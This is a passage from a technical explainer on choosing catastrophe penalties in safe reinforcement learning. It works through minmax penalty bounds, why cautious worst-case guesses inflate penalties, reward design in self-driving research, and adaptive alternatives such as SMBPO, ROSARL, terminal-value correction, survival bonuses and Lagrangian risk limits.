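C, the difference between the two actions' chances of avoiding s₁, is |1 − 2p|. It doesn't appear in the threshold because choosing the safer action reduces the expected penalty and increases the expected step costs, and both changes are proportional to C. When p is close to 0.5, the safer action reduces the risk only slightly, so both changes are small.

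The diameter D is 2 or 1/(1 − p), whichever is larger. Rewards range from −1 to 0, so the paper's bound is simply D/C:

| p | C | D | Exact threshold | Threshold for the worst rewards | D/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.96 | 27.5 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 11 | 11.1 | 12.5 |

The bound matches the exact threshold only when p = 0. At p = 0.4, a penalty of 3 already makes the optimal policy as safe as possible, while the paper's bound is 10.

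One could defend the claim by pointing out that the authors want a penalty that works for any task rewards, not only for a cost of 1 per step. The fifth column tests this. It allows any reward between −1 and 0 for each ordinary step and picks the combination that most favors the riskier action. For p below 0.5, this means that the first step of a₁ costs 1, the first step of a₂ is free if it leads to s₂, and every step from s₂ costs 1. The threshold becomes

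(1 − p)/(1 − 2p) + 1/(1 − p).

Controllability now matters because the riskier action also has the lower cost. The threshold grows without limit as p approaches 0.5, but it is still well below D/C. At p = 0.4, a penalty of 5 is enough for every set of rewards in the range, so the bound of 10 isn't exact under this reading either.

The paper contains evidence against the claim. Nangue Tasse and colleagues observe that when p is close to 0.5, a penalty of 1/C is enough to make the optimal policy safe. Since D is 2 there, 1/C is half of the supposedly exact bound. They also report that D alone is the worst choice for this chain. This is consistent with the calculation, in which D is below the exact threshold for every p except 0, where the two are equal and the agent is indifferent.

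At p = 0.49, the safer action fails 49% of the time and the other fails 51%, so even a penalty of 100 can reduce the failure rate by only two percentage points. At p = 0.5, both actions are equally dangerous, so the penalty has no effect on safety.

An experiment with lava in a small grid has the same limitation. Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate its own penalty during training and varied the probability that a random action would replace the one it chose. As this probability rose, the agent learned a larger penalty but still failed more often. It started next to the lava, so no policy could remove the risk of a random move into it.

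In a later poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues weakened the claim. They define the minmax penalty as the smallest one that leads to safe optimal policies whatever the task rewards are, and use D and C only to calculate lower and upper limits for it. They also state that estimating the penalty accurately is *NP-hard*, which means no known method can do it efficiently for every large task. They still describe the penalty as a strict bound in their code repository, but that description can fit either the old definition or the new one.

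*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. The agent can track this difference during training without calculating D or C.

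## Why do designers end up with very large penalties, and what do these do to learning?

Designers rarely know the worst case exactly, so they have to guess how high step costs can go, how long a doomed agent can stall, and how small a risk the agent might accept to save costs. Each cautious guess raises the penalty, and these increases multiply together.

### How cautious guesses multiply

Suppose a robot's steps typically cost 1 but can cost up to 5. The discount factor is 0.99, a doomed robot can delay the catastrophe by up to 10 steps, and the smallest risk it can choose to take is 5%. Taking the worst case for each gives a penalty of

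5 × 100 × 1.106 / 0.05 ≈ 11,000.

| Assumption | Factor | Penalty so far |
|---|---|---|
| A typical step costs 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The task never ends and γ = 0.99 | × 100 | 100 |
| Every step could cost the maximum of 5 | × 5 | 500 |
| The penalty comes 10 steps late, and doomed steps are free | × 1.106 | 553 |
| The risky action causes the catastrophe only 5% of the time | × 20 | 11,057 |

The long horizon and the small risk account for most of the total, while the delay adds only 11%.

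The robot needs a penalty of 11,000 only if three worst cases occur in the same state: every future step costs 5, doomed steps are free, and the risky action saves the entire remaining cost whenever it succeeds. A more ordinary shortcut might reduce the remaining cost from a typical 100 to 90, with a 5% chance of an immediate catastrophe. The penalty then only has to exceed 90 + 10/0.05 = 290.

But if all the worst cases occur together in one corner of the warehouse, a single constant penalty has to be 11,000 everywhere, even where 290 would be enough.

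A designer who doubts the guesses raises the penalty further. If the designer doubles the guesses for the maximum cost, the horizon and the delay, and halves the guess for the smallest risk, the penalty comes to about 88,000.

### The argument for erring high

A designer who suspects that a penalty of 11,000 is far too large may still have a good reason to keep it, because a penalty that is slightly too small reverses the agent's preference, as P = 39 does for the delivery robot. The robot behaves the same at P = 41 million as at P = 41, because it never falls and so never incurs the penalty.

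Massiani and colleagues' threshold theorem generalizes this. Once the penalty exceeds the threshold, every safe state has the same value as in a task where unsafe policies are forbidden. Raising the penalty further lowers only the values of doomed states, which the best policy never enters from a safe state, so the best safe policy stays the same.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics. When outcomes are random, even the best policy may sometimes incur the penalty, so the penalty's size still affects which policy is best. For the robot that could choose its distance from the ledge, the best distance was ln P metres. Raising P from 1,000 to 11,000 increases that distance from 6.9 to 9.3 metres, which raises the cost of every trip.

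The result also applies only if the designer tolerates no risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which one action earns a reward but leads to failure, and the designer allows the agent to take it with a probability of up to 10%. The best policy always takes this action if the penalty is below a critical value and never takes it if the penalty is above that value. At exactly the critical value, every probability gives the same return, so no penalty makes 10% the only best choice. With a larger penalty, the agent gives up the reward that the designer was willing to take a risk for.

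Finally, the proof requires exact values. A neural network calculates its value estimates from the same parameters, so learning a very low value for a doomed state can also change its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when values are approximate. They warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration or make the problem *ill-conditioned*, meaning that small errors greatly change the solution. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

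### Rare catastrophes make estimates noisy

An agent that learns from experience has to estimate how much the catastrophe adds to its average cost. Suppose P is 10,000 and the catastrophe happens in one episode out of 1,000. The penalty then adds 10,000/1,000 = 10 to the mean cost of an episode. It also adds random variation with a standard deviation of

10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 316.

The typical error of an average over n episodes is 316/√n, so estimating the true average of 10 to within 1 takes about 100,000 episodes. About 100 of them will end in the catastrophe.

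The number of episodes grows with the square of the penalty:

| Penalty P | Added to the mean cost | Standard deviation | Episodes for a typical error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3,161 | 10 million |

A larger penalty magnifies the effect of errors in the agent's estimate of how often the catastrophe happens. After 100,000 episodes, the agent can estimate that frequency to within about 10%, whatever P is. But it has to compare the expected penalty with its step costs, and a 10% error in an expected penalty of 100 equals the cost of ten steps.

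The noise is worse for a learner that updates its policy after each small batch of episodes. With 100 episodes per batch, about 90% of batches contain no catastrophe, so nothing in them discourages the agent from going near the ledge. A batch with one catastrophe has an average cost 100 higher than usual, although the true effect is only 10, so the learner gives the risk ten times its proper weight in that update.

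### Large penalties hide small differences

Even without this noise, a large penalty can make it hard to choose among safe actions. With P = 11,000, the values a network has to learn range from about −11,000 to 0. If its typical error is 1% of that range, its estimates are off by 110, more than the typical remaining cost of 100. They are still accurate enough to show that driving off the ledge is far worse than staying on it. But a direct route and a ten-step detour differ by at most 10, so the network can't reliably rank them.

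The usual way of training value networks adds to the problem because it minimizes squared error, which gives large errors far more influence than small ones. If a network estimates a value near zero just before its first catastrophe, the squared error is about 11,000², or 121 million. An estimate that is off by 10 in an ordinary state has a squared error of 100, so the catastrophe adds as much to the training loss as about 1.2 million of these ordinary errors.

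How much this matters depends on the learner. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state can store −11,000 for one state without directly changing its estimates for the others.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the differences between safe actions stay just as small compared with the penalty. If the designer divides all the rewards by 11,000, the penalty becomes 1 and the typical remaining cost becomes about 0.009. An error of 1% of the penalty is then 0.01, which is still larger than the remaining cost. The smaller numbers may suit the training software better, however.

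*Clipping*, which limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, does change these proportions. It reduces the penalty from 11,000 to 1 but leaves a step cost of 1 unchanged, so the delivery robot would drive off the ledge at the first opportunity.

### Agents that stand still

When an agent is allowed to do nothing, a large penalty can also stop it from practising. Suppose the delivery robot can stand still forever at a cost of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, standing still costs 100 in total, while delivering from 40 steps away costs about 33. A beginner that tries to deliver crashes immediately with probability q and otherwise succeeds. Trying is better than standing still when

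(1 − q) × 33 + qP < 100.

At P = 101, driving is better than standing still unless the robot crashes in more than about 98% of its attempts. At P = 11,000, driving is better only if the robot crashes in fewer than about 0.6%. A robot that crashes 5% of the time is therefore right to stand still at the larger penalty, but it then gets no practice that would improve its driving.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the same trap for self-driving cars. They point out that a collision penalty can discourage either crashes or driving altogether, depending on how well the car currently drives.

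Designers can avoid the trap by starting with an agent that already has some skill. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained comparison agents with penalties of 1 and 1,000 for each step that left the safe region. For a simulated quadrotor, training began with a policy that had already learned to follow a flight path, to avoid poor exploration at the start.

### Experiments that varied the penalty

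Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and learning time in their grid with lava. The agent starts beside the lava and has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives +1. On a quarter of its steps, a random action replaces the one it chose. The agent used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, and all its value estimates started at zero. The researchers trained it for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs.

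The researchers varied the reward for entering the lava from 0 to −5, so the largest penalty was worth 50 steps. With small penalties, the agent learned unsafe policies that ended episodes early in the lava. Large penalties slowed convergence. The researchers plotted normalized results, which show the direction of the effect but not how many extra steps a particular penalty requires.

Sampling noise could explain some of the slowdown. If the agent has four possible moves, a random action takes it into the adjacent lava on about 6% of steps, even when it chose a safe move. With a learning rate of 0.1, the resulting fluctuations in its estimate have a standard deviation of about 0.28 at P = 5, which is almost three times the step cost, compared with about half the step cost at P = 1.

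A robot-arm experiment tested larger penalties with a neural network. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, used PPO to train a simulated arm to reach a goal past two pillars that it couldn't observe. Each step cost 0.05 plus the distance to the goal, and reaching the goal earned a bonus of 5. The arm could pass through the pillars, but it incurred a penalty for each step inside one. Hao raised this penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, and also tested the trained arms with thicker pillars:

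| Penalty per step inside a pillar | Arms trained | Average closest distance to a pillar | Safe success, original pillars | Safe success, thickest pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |

Safe success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar. With the original pillars, raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 did not improve safe success, because it mostly replaced collisions with failures to reach the goal in time. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, while the share in which the arm avoided the pillars but ran out of time rose from 1.0% to 8.8%. Only ten arms were trained with a penalty of 10, so the exact figures are uncertain.

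The larger penalty also did little to keep the arm away from the pillars, because it is zero everywhere outside them. An arm gets no penalty whether it passes 1 mm or 50 mm from a pillar. The pillars moved slightly during training, which gave the arm some reason to leave room, but only three of the ten arms trained with a penalty of 10 stayed more than 20 mm away. When Hao kept the penalty at 0.2 and added a cost for coming close to a pillar, the average distance rose to 47.9 mm and safe success with the thickest pillars rose to 89.4%.

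In Hao's preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and without the cost for coming close, the arm ended up colliding in every episode. Hao therefore let the arm pass through the pillars. The size of the penalty may explain the collisions, though Hao treats them as a failure to learn. If those runs also used a penalty of 0.2, an untrained arm had a strong incentive to collide, because wandering for the full 100 steps costs at least 0.05 × 63.4 ≈ 3.2 after discounting, about 16 times the penalty.

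The best penalty also varies between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies agents with a safeguard that corrects unsafe actions and a penalty for proposing them. In two tasks, learning was stable at every penalty tested. A quadrotor needed one of the higher penalties, while a low one worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the agent and its goal. There, the most direct actions were usually unsafe, so the penalty conflicted with the goal.

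*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports a similar finding from a small grid world. The required penalty depended on the scale of the safety constraint and did not have to be huge.

These experiments support the idea that penalty size involves a trade-off, but they don't test the extreme values that designers can reach by guessing cautiously. The largest penalty in the lava grid was worth 50 steps, and Hao's largest was 200 times the fixed part of the step cost.

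### What designers of driving rewards chose

Worst-case reasoning leads to very large penalties, but many published designs use small ones. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. For nine of these, they could compare the return of a car that crashes halfway through its trip with that of one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher return.

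The table covers the eight that penalized collisions and leaves out the ninth, which was for a racing game. The last column gives the penalty at which crashing halfway would be as good as staying parked, calculated from Knox and colleagues' figures. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator.

| Driving task | Collision penalty | Penalty needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians (2019) | about 2,300 at average speed | 104 |
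| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 10 | 0.9 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 662 |
| Highway (2019) | 10 | 684 |
| CARLA, end-to-end driving (2020) | 1 | 575 |
| CARLA, with a motion planner (2020) | 50 | 3,936 |
| CARLA, with imitation learning (2018) | 100 | 17,000 |
| CARLA, original benchmark (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 |

Most of the cars that preferred the crash did so because of the rewards for speed or distance they accumulated before it, not because crashing let them escape step costs. The car at the roundabout, for example, earns about 600 before a collision with a penalty of 10.

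Knox and colleagues left out discounting, although most of the original papers used it in training. Including it doesn't fix the roundabout reward, because the car still earns about 530 before the crash at the roundabout paper's discount factor of 0.99. In the end-to-end driving task, discounting makes the penalty even weaker. The crash comes 600 steps after the start, which reduces the penalty to about 0.2% of its full size when the car sets off.

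The reward would favor driving over staying parked even if the car were very likely to crash. Completing the trip was still worth more than crashing in all nine cases, so these results don't mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose.

For the two reward functions that favored staying parked, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving became the worse choice. The limits were one crash every 0.11 km at the intersection and one every 1.02 km among pedestrians. Even the second, stricter limit allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometer as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

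We can use the same method to find the penalty needed to make the car at least as safe as that teenager, who has about one collision every 2,000 km. Each trip across the intersection is 0.02 km long, so this allows one collision in about 100,000 trips. A successful trip is worth 1.8 more than staying parked, so the collision penalty has to be about 100,000 × 1.8 = 180,000, instead of 10. If a car in training crashed once in every 1,000 trips, its collision penalties would average 180 per trip, with a standard deviation of about 5,700.

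How designers choose rewards helps explain why their penalties are so much smaller. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. This favors penalties that make training easier, whether or not they reflect how bad a collision is.

More recent work still uses hand-picked penalties. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes driving rewards with manually chosen collision penalties, as well as penalties that increase with the speed of impact. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model receives a reward of −1 for hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle, the same as for running a stop sign.

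## Can a designer avoid guessing the worst case?

During training, an agent learns much of what a designer would otherwise have to guess, such as the largest cost it has met and the lowest value it has estimated for any state. Some methods calculate the penalty from this information and keep updating it. Others change the value assigned to the end of an episode, or do without a fixed penalty. The designer still has to choose something in every method, but it is often easier to choose than P.

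### A penalty calculated from observed rewards

Thomas and colleagues built their bound for delayed catastrophes into a learning algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). The bound depends on the highest and lowest ordinary rewards and on H, the longest fatal delay. SMBPO takes the two rewards from experience, so the designer supplies only H and a test that recognizes a catastrophe. After collecting some data with random actions, the algorithm repeats five steps:

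1. Run an episode with the current policy and store what happened.
2. Retrain a set of neural networks that predict the next state and reward.
3. Recalculate C, the penalty per step after a catastrophe, from the highest and lowest rewards so far.
4. Start from stored states and use the networks to simulate H further steps.
5. Train the value estimates and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated steps.

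The simulated steps let the agent learn from falls without actually falling. SMBPO also uses the current C each time it calculates a learning target, so an increase in C applies to earlier falls too.

Suppose the delivery robot uses this method with γ = 0.99, H = 10 and a cost of 1 per step. After one episode, its highest and lowest rewards are both −1, and the bound gives C = 1, equivalent to a one-off penalty of 100. This is exactly c/(1 − γ), and the designer did not have to guess it.

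The method is less precise when rewards vary. With a goal worth 50, the first delivery raises the penalty to about 640, far more than necessary. For the robot with slipping wheels, the penalty is zero until the first slip and about 2,200 afterwards, although anything above 100 would be enough. The initial zero penalty is less harmful than it may seem, because a robot that has never incurred a cost hasn't learned that there is one to escape.

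Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. The robots earned rewards for moving forward, minus a small cost for effort. An episode ended when the robot fell or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. The researchers ran each algorithm with five random seeds. They used γ = 0.99 and simulated 10 steps ahead, which worked slightly better than 5. They compared SMBPO with six other methods:

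| Method | How it discourages falling |
|---|---|
| MBPO | It doesn't; this is SMBPO with C = 0 |
| MBPO+bonus | An alive bonus on every step |
| Recovery RL | A backup policy takes over when the estimated risk is high |
| Lagrangian relaxation | An adjustable multiplier on the estimated risk |
| SQRL | An adjustable multiplier, plus a filter that rejects risky actions |
| RCPO | A penalty proportional to the estimated risk |

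SMBPO's returns were similar to or better than those of the last four methods, with a fraction of their falls. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but fell more often. The comparison with MBPO is the better test of the penalty, since the two algorithms are otherwise the same. The last four methods had no predictive networks, and that difference could instead explain their extra falls. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to fewer falls and slower learning.

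The safety proof covers a more cautious algorithm than the one used in the experiments. In the proof, the agent considers a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and assumes the worst of these will occur. In the experiments, the agent averaged over the networks' predictions because this worked better. Thomas and colleagues suspect that assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

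Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random outcomes, but its condition can't work as written. The extension separates actions whose risk can be kept below p from riskier ones, and assumes the riskier ones lead to a catastrophe within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for C divides by qγ^H − p, which must be positive. But q can't exceed p, as they note, so the divisor is always negative. If rewards can be both positive and negative, no penalty meets the condition. The underlying difficulty is again the 1/ε problem, because two actions on opposite sides of p can have almost the same risk.

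### A penalty calculated from value estimates

The largest single cost can greatly overstate the remaining cost, as it does for the robot with slipping wheels. An agent's value estimates are closer to what the designer needs, because they already reflect how often each cost occurs and how long the task lasts.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use this in *ROSARL*. Their algorithm records the highest and lowest rewards the agent has received and the highest and lowest state values it has estimated. All four records start at zero. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with a penalty equal to the gap between the highest and lowest state values. If the lowest reward so far is an even larger penalty, the algorithm uses that instead. The rule comes from their D/C bound, with C set to 1 as in a task without randomness.

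In a small lava grid, the learned penalty grew with the chance of random moves. When there were no random moves, a fairly small penalty kept failures low and returns high. When random moves were more likely, the larger penalties led the agent to take longer, safer routes.

For a harder test, they used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to reach a goal that moved each time the robot got there, while avoiding fixed hazards. The researchers made any collision end the episode with a reward of −1. They added their rule to TRPO, a policy-training method related to PPO, and compared it with plain TRPO and with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which both limit the expected number of collisions. They set that limit to zero, the best value they found, and averaged the results over ten seeds.

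With the three comparison methods, the robot earned high returns but kept colliding. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns, because the robot was rewarded for moving toward the goal and a safe route is less direct. In a simpler task with one large hazard, run with five seeds, changing the chance of random moves made little difference to failures or returns.

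These tasks rewarded progress and had no fixed step cost. The results are therefore evidence that the rule can stop a robot from taking risky shortcuts, but they don't show whether it can stop one from crashing to escape step costs.

The 2026 successor, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keeps only the gap between the highest and lowest value estimates. The method changes only the agent's rewards, so it works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that agents using it learned safe policies in continuous control tasks with many inputs.

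The rule also adjusts the penalty after two changes to the rewards that can leave a fixed penalty too small. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the value estimates and the penalty grow tenfold, so the ratio P/c stays the same. If the designer subtracts 10 from every reward, as Kobayashi did in his pendulum experiment, the lowest estimates in an endless task with γ = 0.99 fall by about 1,000, and the penalty grows to match. This second adjustment works only if the highest recorded value stays near zero, where it starts in *ROSARL*. In an endless task with the same γ where every step costs 1, the correct value of every safe state is −100. An agent that began with these estimates and recorded no others would have −100 as both its highest and lowest value, so it would calculate a penalty of zero.

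### What happens while the estimates are poor

All records start at zero, so the penalty is far too small at first. After the delivery robot's first step, the *ROSARL* rule gives a penalty of 1, which is no more than the cost of an ordinary step. If the robot is beside the ledge, driving off appears to end the trip at little cost.

Falling can then raise the penalty. Suppose the robot is one square from the ledge and its best plan is to drive off. It loses c on the first step and P on the next, so the value of that square drops to −(c + γP). If this is the lowest value so far and the highest is still zero, the penalty rises from P to c + γP. Each repetition adds another term of the sum S, so the penalty climbs toward c/(1 − γ). The penalty stops rising sooner if delivering becomes the better choice.

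At γ = 0.99, the penalty takes about 40 such rounds to exceed 33.1, the cost of a 40-step delivery. The penalty rises faster if the robot also explores squares farther from the ledge. In each round, the robot must fall often enough to learn the new penalty, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a real warehouse.

The penalty can also stop rising before it is large enough. In the deterministic version of the paper's four-state chain, the agent can enter the unsafe state in one step or reach the goal in two, and the penalty has to exceed 2. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all estimates at zero. The state next to the goal has a value of −1. The starting state can't have a value below −P, because the agent can always enter the unsafe state and incur P. At P = 1, the lowest value is −1 and the highest is 0, so the penalty stays at 1 and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe state.

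TRPO does better here because it estimates the value of its current policy, including any suboptimal moves. At P = 1, a policy that sometimes takes the two-step route gives the starting state a value between −1 and −2, which raises the penalty. With exact estimates, the penalty approaches 2 but never exceeds it. Estimation errors can push it above 2, since the records keep the most extreme estimates. This may be why Nangue Tasse and colleagues found no need to add a safety margin in practice.

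Keeping the extremes also has a drawback. If a network once mistakenly gives a state a value of −5,000, the penalty stays at 5,000 or more even after the network corrects the error.

Better estimates don't solve the problem of small risks. For the robot to choose the safe 100-step route over a 90-step route with a 1% chance of falling, the penalty has to exceed 1,090. With accurate estimates, the rule's penalty settles near 90, because such a rare fall barely lowers the value of the starting state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect accidental failures to keep raising the penalty slowly in random tasks, but here it stops rising far below 1,090. In their 2024 poster, they say the practical method estimates a bound, not the exact penalty.

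### Lowering the value of the ending itself

Kobayashi replaces the usual value of zero at the end of an episode with a deliberately low one. The learner keeps its estimate V′ for the final state and subtracts a correction U:

target = r + γV′ − U.

He derives the correction by imagining that the agent passes through the final state into a state it can never leave, and then adjusts the result so that U is never negative. For γ close to 1, it is approximately

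U ≈ (λ/4) × (|V′ − V| + |r/(1 − γ) − V|),

where V is the estimate for the state before the ending and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Kobayashi used λ = 0.5. The first difference measures how much the value changed on the last step, and the second compares V with the value of receiving the last reward forever. Both are close to zero if the agent has settled into a steady situation, so the correction is largest when the episode ends abruptly.

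For the delivery robot at the ledge, V is −33.1 with γ = 0.99, and r/(1 − γ) is −100. If the network gives about the same value to the final state after a fall, U is about 8. The target for falling is then about −42, which is worse than delivering, even though the designer set no terminal penalty. If the robot keeps falling and the nearby estimates decrease together, they move toward −100, the worst-case bound.

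In an endless task with a constant step cost, however, V, V′ and r/(1 − γ) are all −100, so the correction is zero and falling looks as good as carrying on.

The rule can also make success look worse. On the last step to the goal, V should be −1, but r/(1 − γ) is still −100, so the correction is about 12. For the delivery robot, a designer should therefore apply the rule only to failures.

The method worked well on the double pendulum with rewards shifted to zero or below. The table shows average scores over 12 seeds on two physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet:

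| Simulator and learner | Zero after the end | Estimate kept | Estimate kept and lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, PPO-based | 36 | 61 | 6,020 |
| MuJoCo, SAC-based | 36 | 6,443 | 8,132 |
| PyBullet, PPO-based | 141 | 1,117 | 6,630 |
| PyBullet, SAC-based | 140 | 6,256 | 9,125 |

Results differ widely between seeds. The average of 6,020 has a standard deviation of 4,172, about what we would expect if eight agents learned the task well and four failed completely.

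Results elsewhere were mixed. In a task with negative rewards where a MuJoCo arm reaches for a target, lowering the estimate reduced the PPO-based learner's average score from −8.6 to −11.4. Kobayashi attributes the drop to extra exploration, which slowed learning. In a task where a cheetah runs, lowering the estimate raised the SAC-based learner's score from 433 to 693, but keeping the estimate without lowering it scored slightly higher, at 709.

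The motorised chain of joints gave clearer evidence for the correction. Its reward didn't include the motor current that ended the episode, so a learner that kept its value estimate after a failure got no signal of why the episode had ended, and it repeated the failure. Only the learner that lowered the estimate achieved the synchronised swinging, though Kobayashi ran just three trials per method.

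In the 2025 journal version, Kobayashi reports success in 20 of 24 tasks with different reward designs, compared with 10 of 24 with the usual value of zero. The designer no longer has to calculate a penalty but still has to choose λ and decide which endings count as failures.

### Paying the agent to stay in operation

A designer can also make carrying on more attractive by giving the agent a bonus b on every step. In an endless task that only a catastrophe can end, this bonus has the same effect as a terminal penalty of b/(1 − γ), as shown earlier. The worst-case bound then becomes

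b/(1 − γ) > c/(1 − γ),

or simply b > c. A bonus equal to c makes every step free, so falling and carrying on are equally good. Anything above c makes carrying on better.

The designer now has to know the step cost but not the horizon. If c = 1 and b = 1.1, the bonus adjusts to changes that would require a new fixed penalty:

| Task | Penalty equivalent to the bonus | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|
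| No end, γ = 0.99 | 110 | 100 |
| No end, γ = 0.995 | 220 | 200 |
| 1,000 steps left, γ = 0.999 | 696 | 632 |
| 100 steps left, γ = 0.99 | 69.7 | 63.4 |

The bonus also shrinks in step with the remaining cost as a time limit approaches, without requiring the agent to know the time.

The bonus doesn't remove the effect of a fatal delay. A doomed agent keeps collecting it until the catastrophe, so if its steps are otherwise free, b has to exceed c/γ^k. Varying costs also bring back the need to guess. A robot that sometimes carries a load costing 20 on every step needs a bonus above 20 on those trips. If it gets the same bonus on trips without a load, it collects that bonus for every step it delays finishing.

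That creates a problem for tasks with a goal, because reaching the goal also ends the bonus. With b = 1.1, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the delivery robot earns a net 0.1 per step. Delivering from 40 steps away is worth about 3.3, while driving around forever is worth 0.1/0.01 = 10. The robot will deliver only if the goal carries an extra reward above

γ(b − c)/(1 − γ) = 9.9.

For the trips without a load, where the net reward is 20 per step, the goal reward must exceed 1,980. Without discounting, the return from driving around forever has no upper limit, so no finite goal reward is enough unless something else ends the trip.

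Grześ's work on *reward shaping* explains this side effect and suggests a way around it. Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide an agent while it learns. In the standard method, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions should leave the best policy unchanged because they mostly cancel along a path. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that over an episode of N steps they add up to

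γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

The agent can't change the first state, but its actions affect which state is last and when it gets there, so the remaining term can change the best policy. In Grześ's example, an agent can end the episode at a goal with reward 100 and potential 10, or at one with reward 0 and potential 1,000. Shaping makes the worse goal more attractive whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. His solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state ends the episode, even when a time limit ends it.

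A survival bonus is a special case of this kind of shaping. If every state has a potential of −B, each step adds −γB + B = (1 − γ)B, so a bonus of b corresponds to B = b/(1 − γ). The final term, −γ^N B, is the equivalent terminal penalty. This penalty applies to goals as well as catastrophes because both have a potential of −B.

Setting the potential to zero for every ending, as Grześ recommends, would also remove the penalty for a catastrophe. A designer who wants to keep the penalty should set the potential to zero only at the goal. With b = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, the robot then receives 110 on the step that reaches the goal instead of the usual 1.1. The robot no longer loses any of the bonus by delivering early, but it still does by falling. However, the designer has to calculate the goal reward, b/(1 − γ), so the horizon matters again.

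### Setting a limit on the risk

Instead of choosing a penalty, a designer can choose the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe, δ, and let the algorithm adjust the penalty to meet it. In the *Lagrangian* approach, the agent pays a multiplier M for each catastrophe. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm changes M by

η × (observed failure rate − δ),

where η sets the speed of adjustment and M never goes below zero. If a catastrophe ends the episode, M is simply a terminal penalty that changes during training.

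Suppose the robot can again take the safe 100-step route or the 90-step ledge route with a 1% risk, and the designer allows a 0.1% risk. M starts at zero and η is 100. If the updates follow the true failure rates, each episode on the ledge route adds 100 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.9 to M. After about 1,200 episodes and 12 falls, M passes 1,090 and the robot switches to the safe route. Each safe episode then subtracts 0.1, so M soon drops below 1,090 and the robot goes back to the ledge.

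Over time, the agent takes the ledge route on one trip in ten, and its average risk is exactly 0.1%. No fixed penalty can reliably produce this mix of routes. But the limit holds only on average, and each trip along the ledge still has a 1% risk.

If δ is zero, the multiplier can never fall. It increases after every batch with a catastrophe, so where some risk is unavoidable, it grows forever. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) write in *SB-TRPO* that under such strict limits, existing methods that learn without a model of the environment often either keep causing violations or become too cautious to do the task well. Their method combines a policy change that reduces violations with one that increases reward, and ensures that each update achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible reduction in violations. The designer sets that fraction instead of a penalty.

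Adjustable multipliers still need tuning. When Thomas and colleagues prepared the comparison methods for their robot experiments, they tried multiplier settings from 1 to 1,000 and risk limits from 0.2 to 0.4. They ended up with these values:

| Setting | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lagrangian relaxation multiplier | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
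| SQRL multiplier | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| RCPO multiplier | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The risk limit was tuned for Recovery RL and then reused for the other methods, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Even so, the best setting for Lagrangian relaxation differed by a factor of 1,000 between robots. The designer doesn't have to choose a final penalty but must still choose an acceptable risk and the settings that control the multiplier.

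### Judging a path by its worst event

An agent can escape its remaining costs only if its return adds them up. *Worst-event value functions* don't. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, use them for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal and stay safe, both on the way there and afterwards. The designer supplies two functions:

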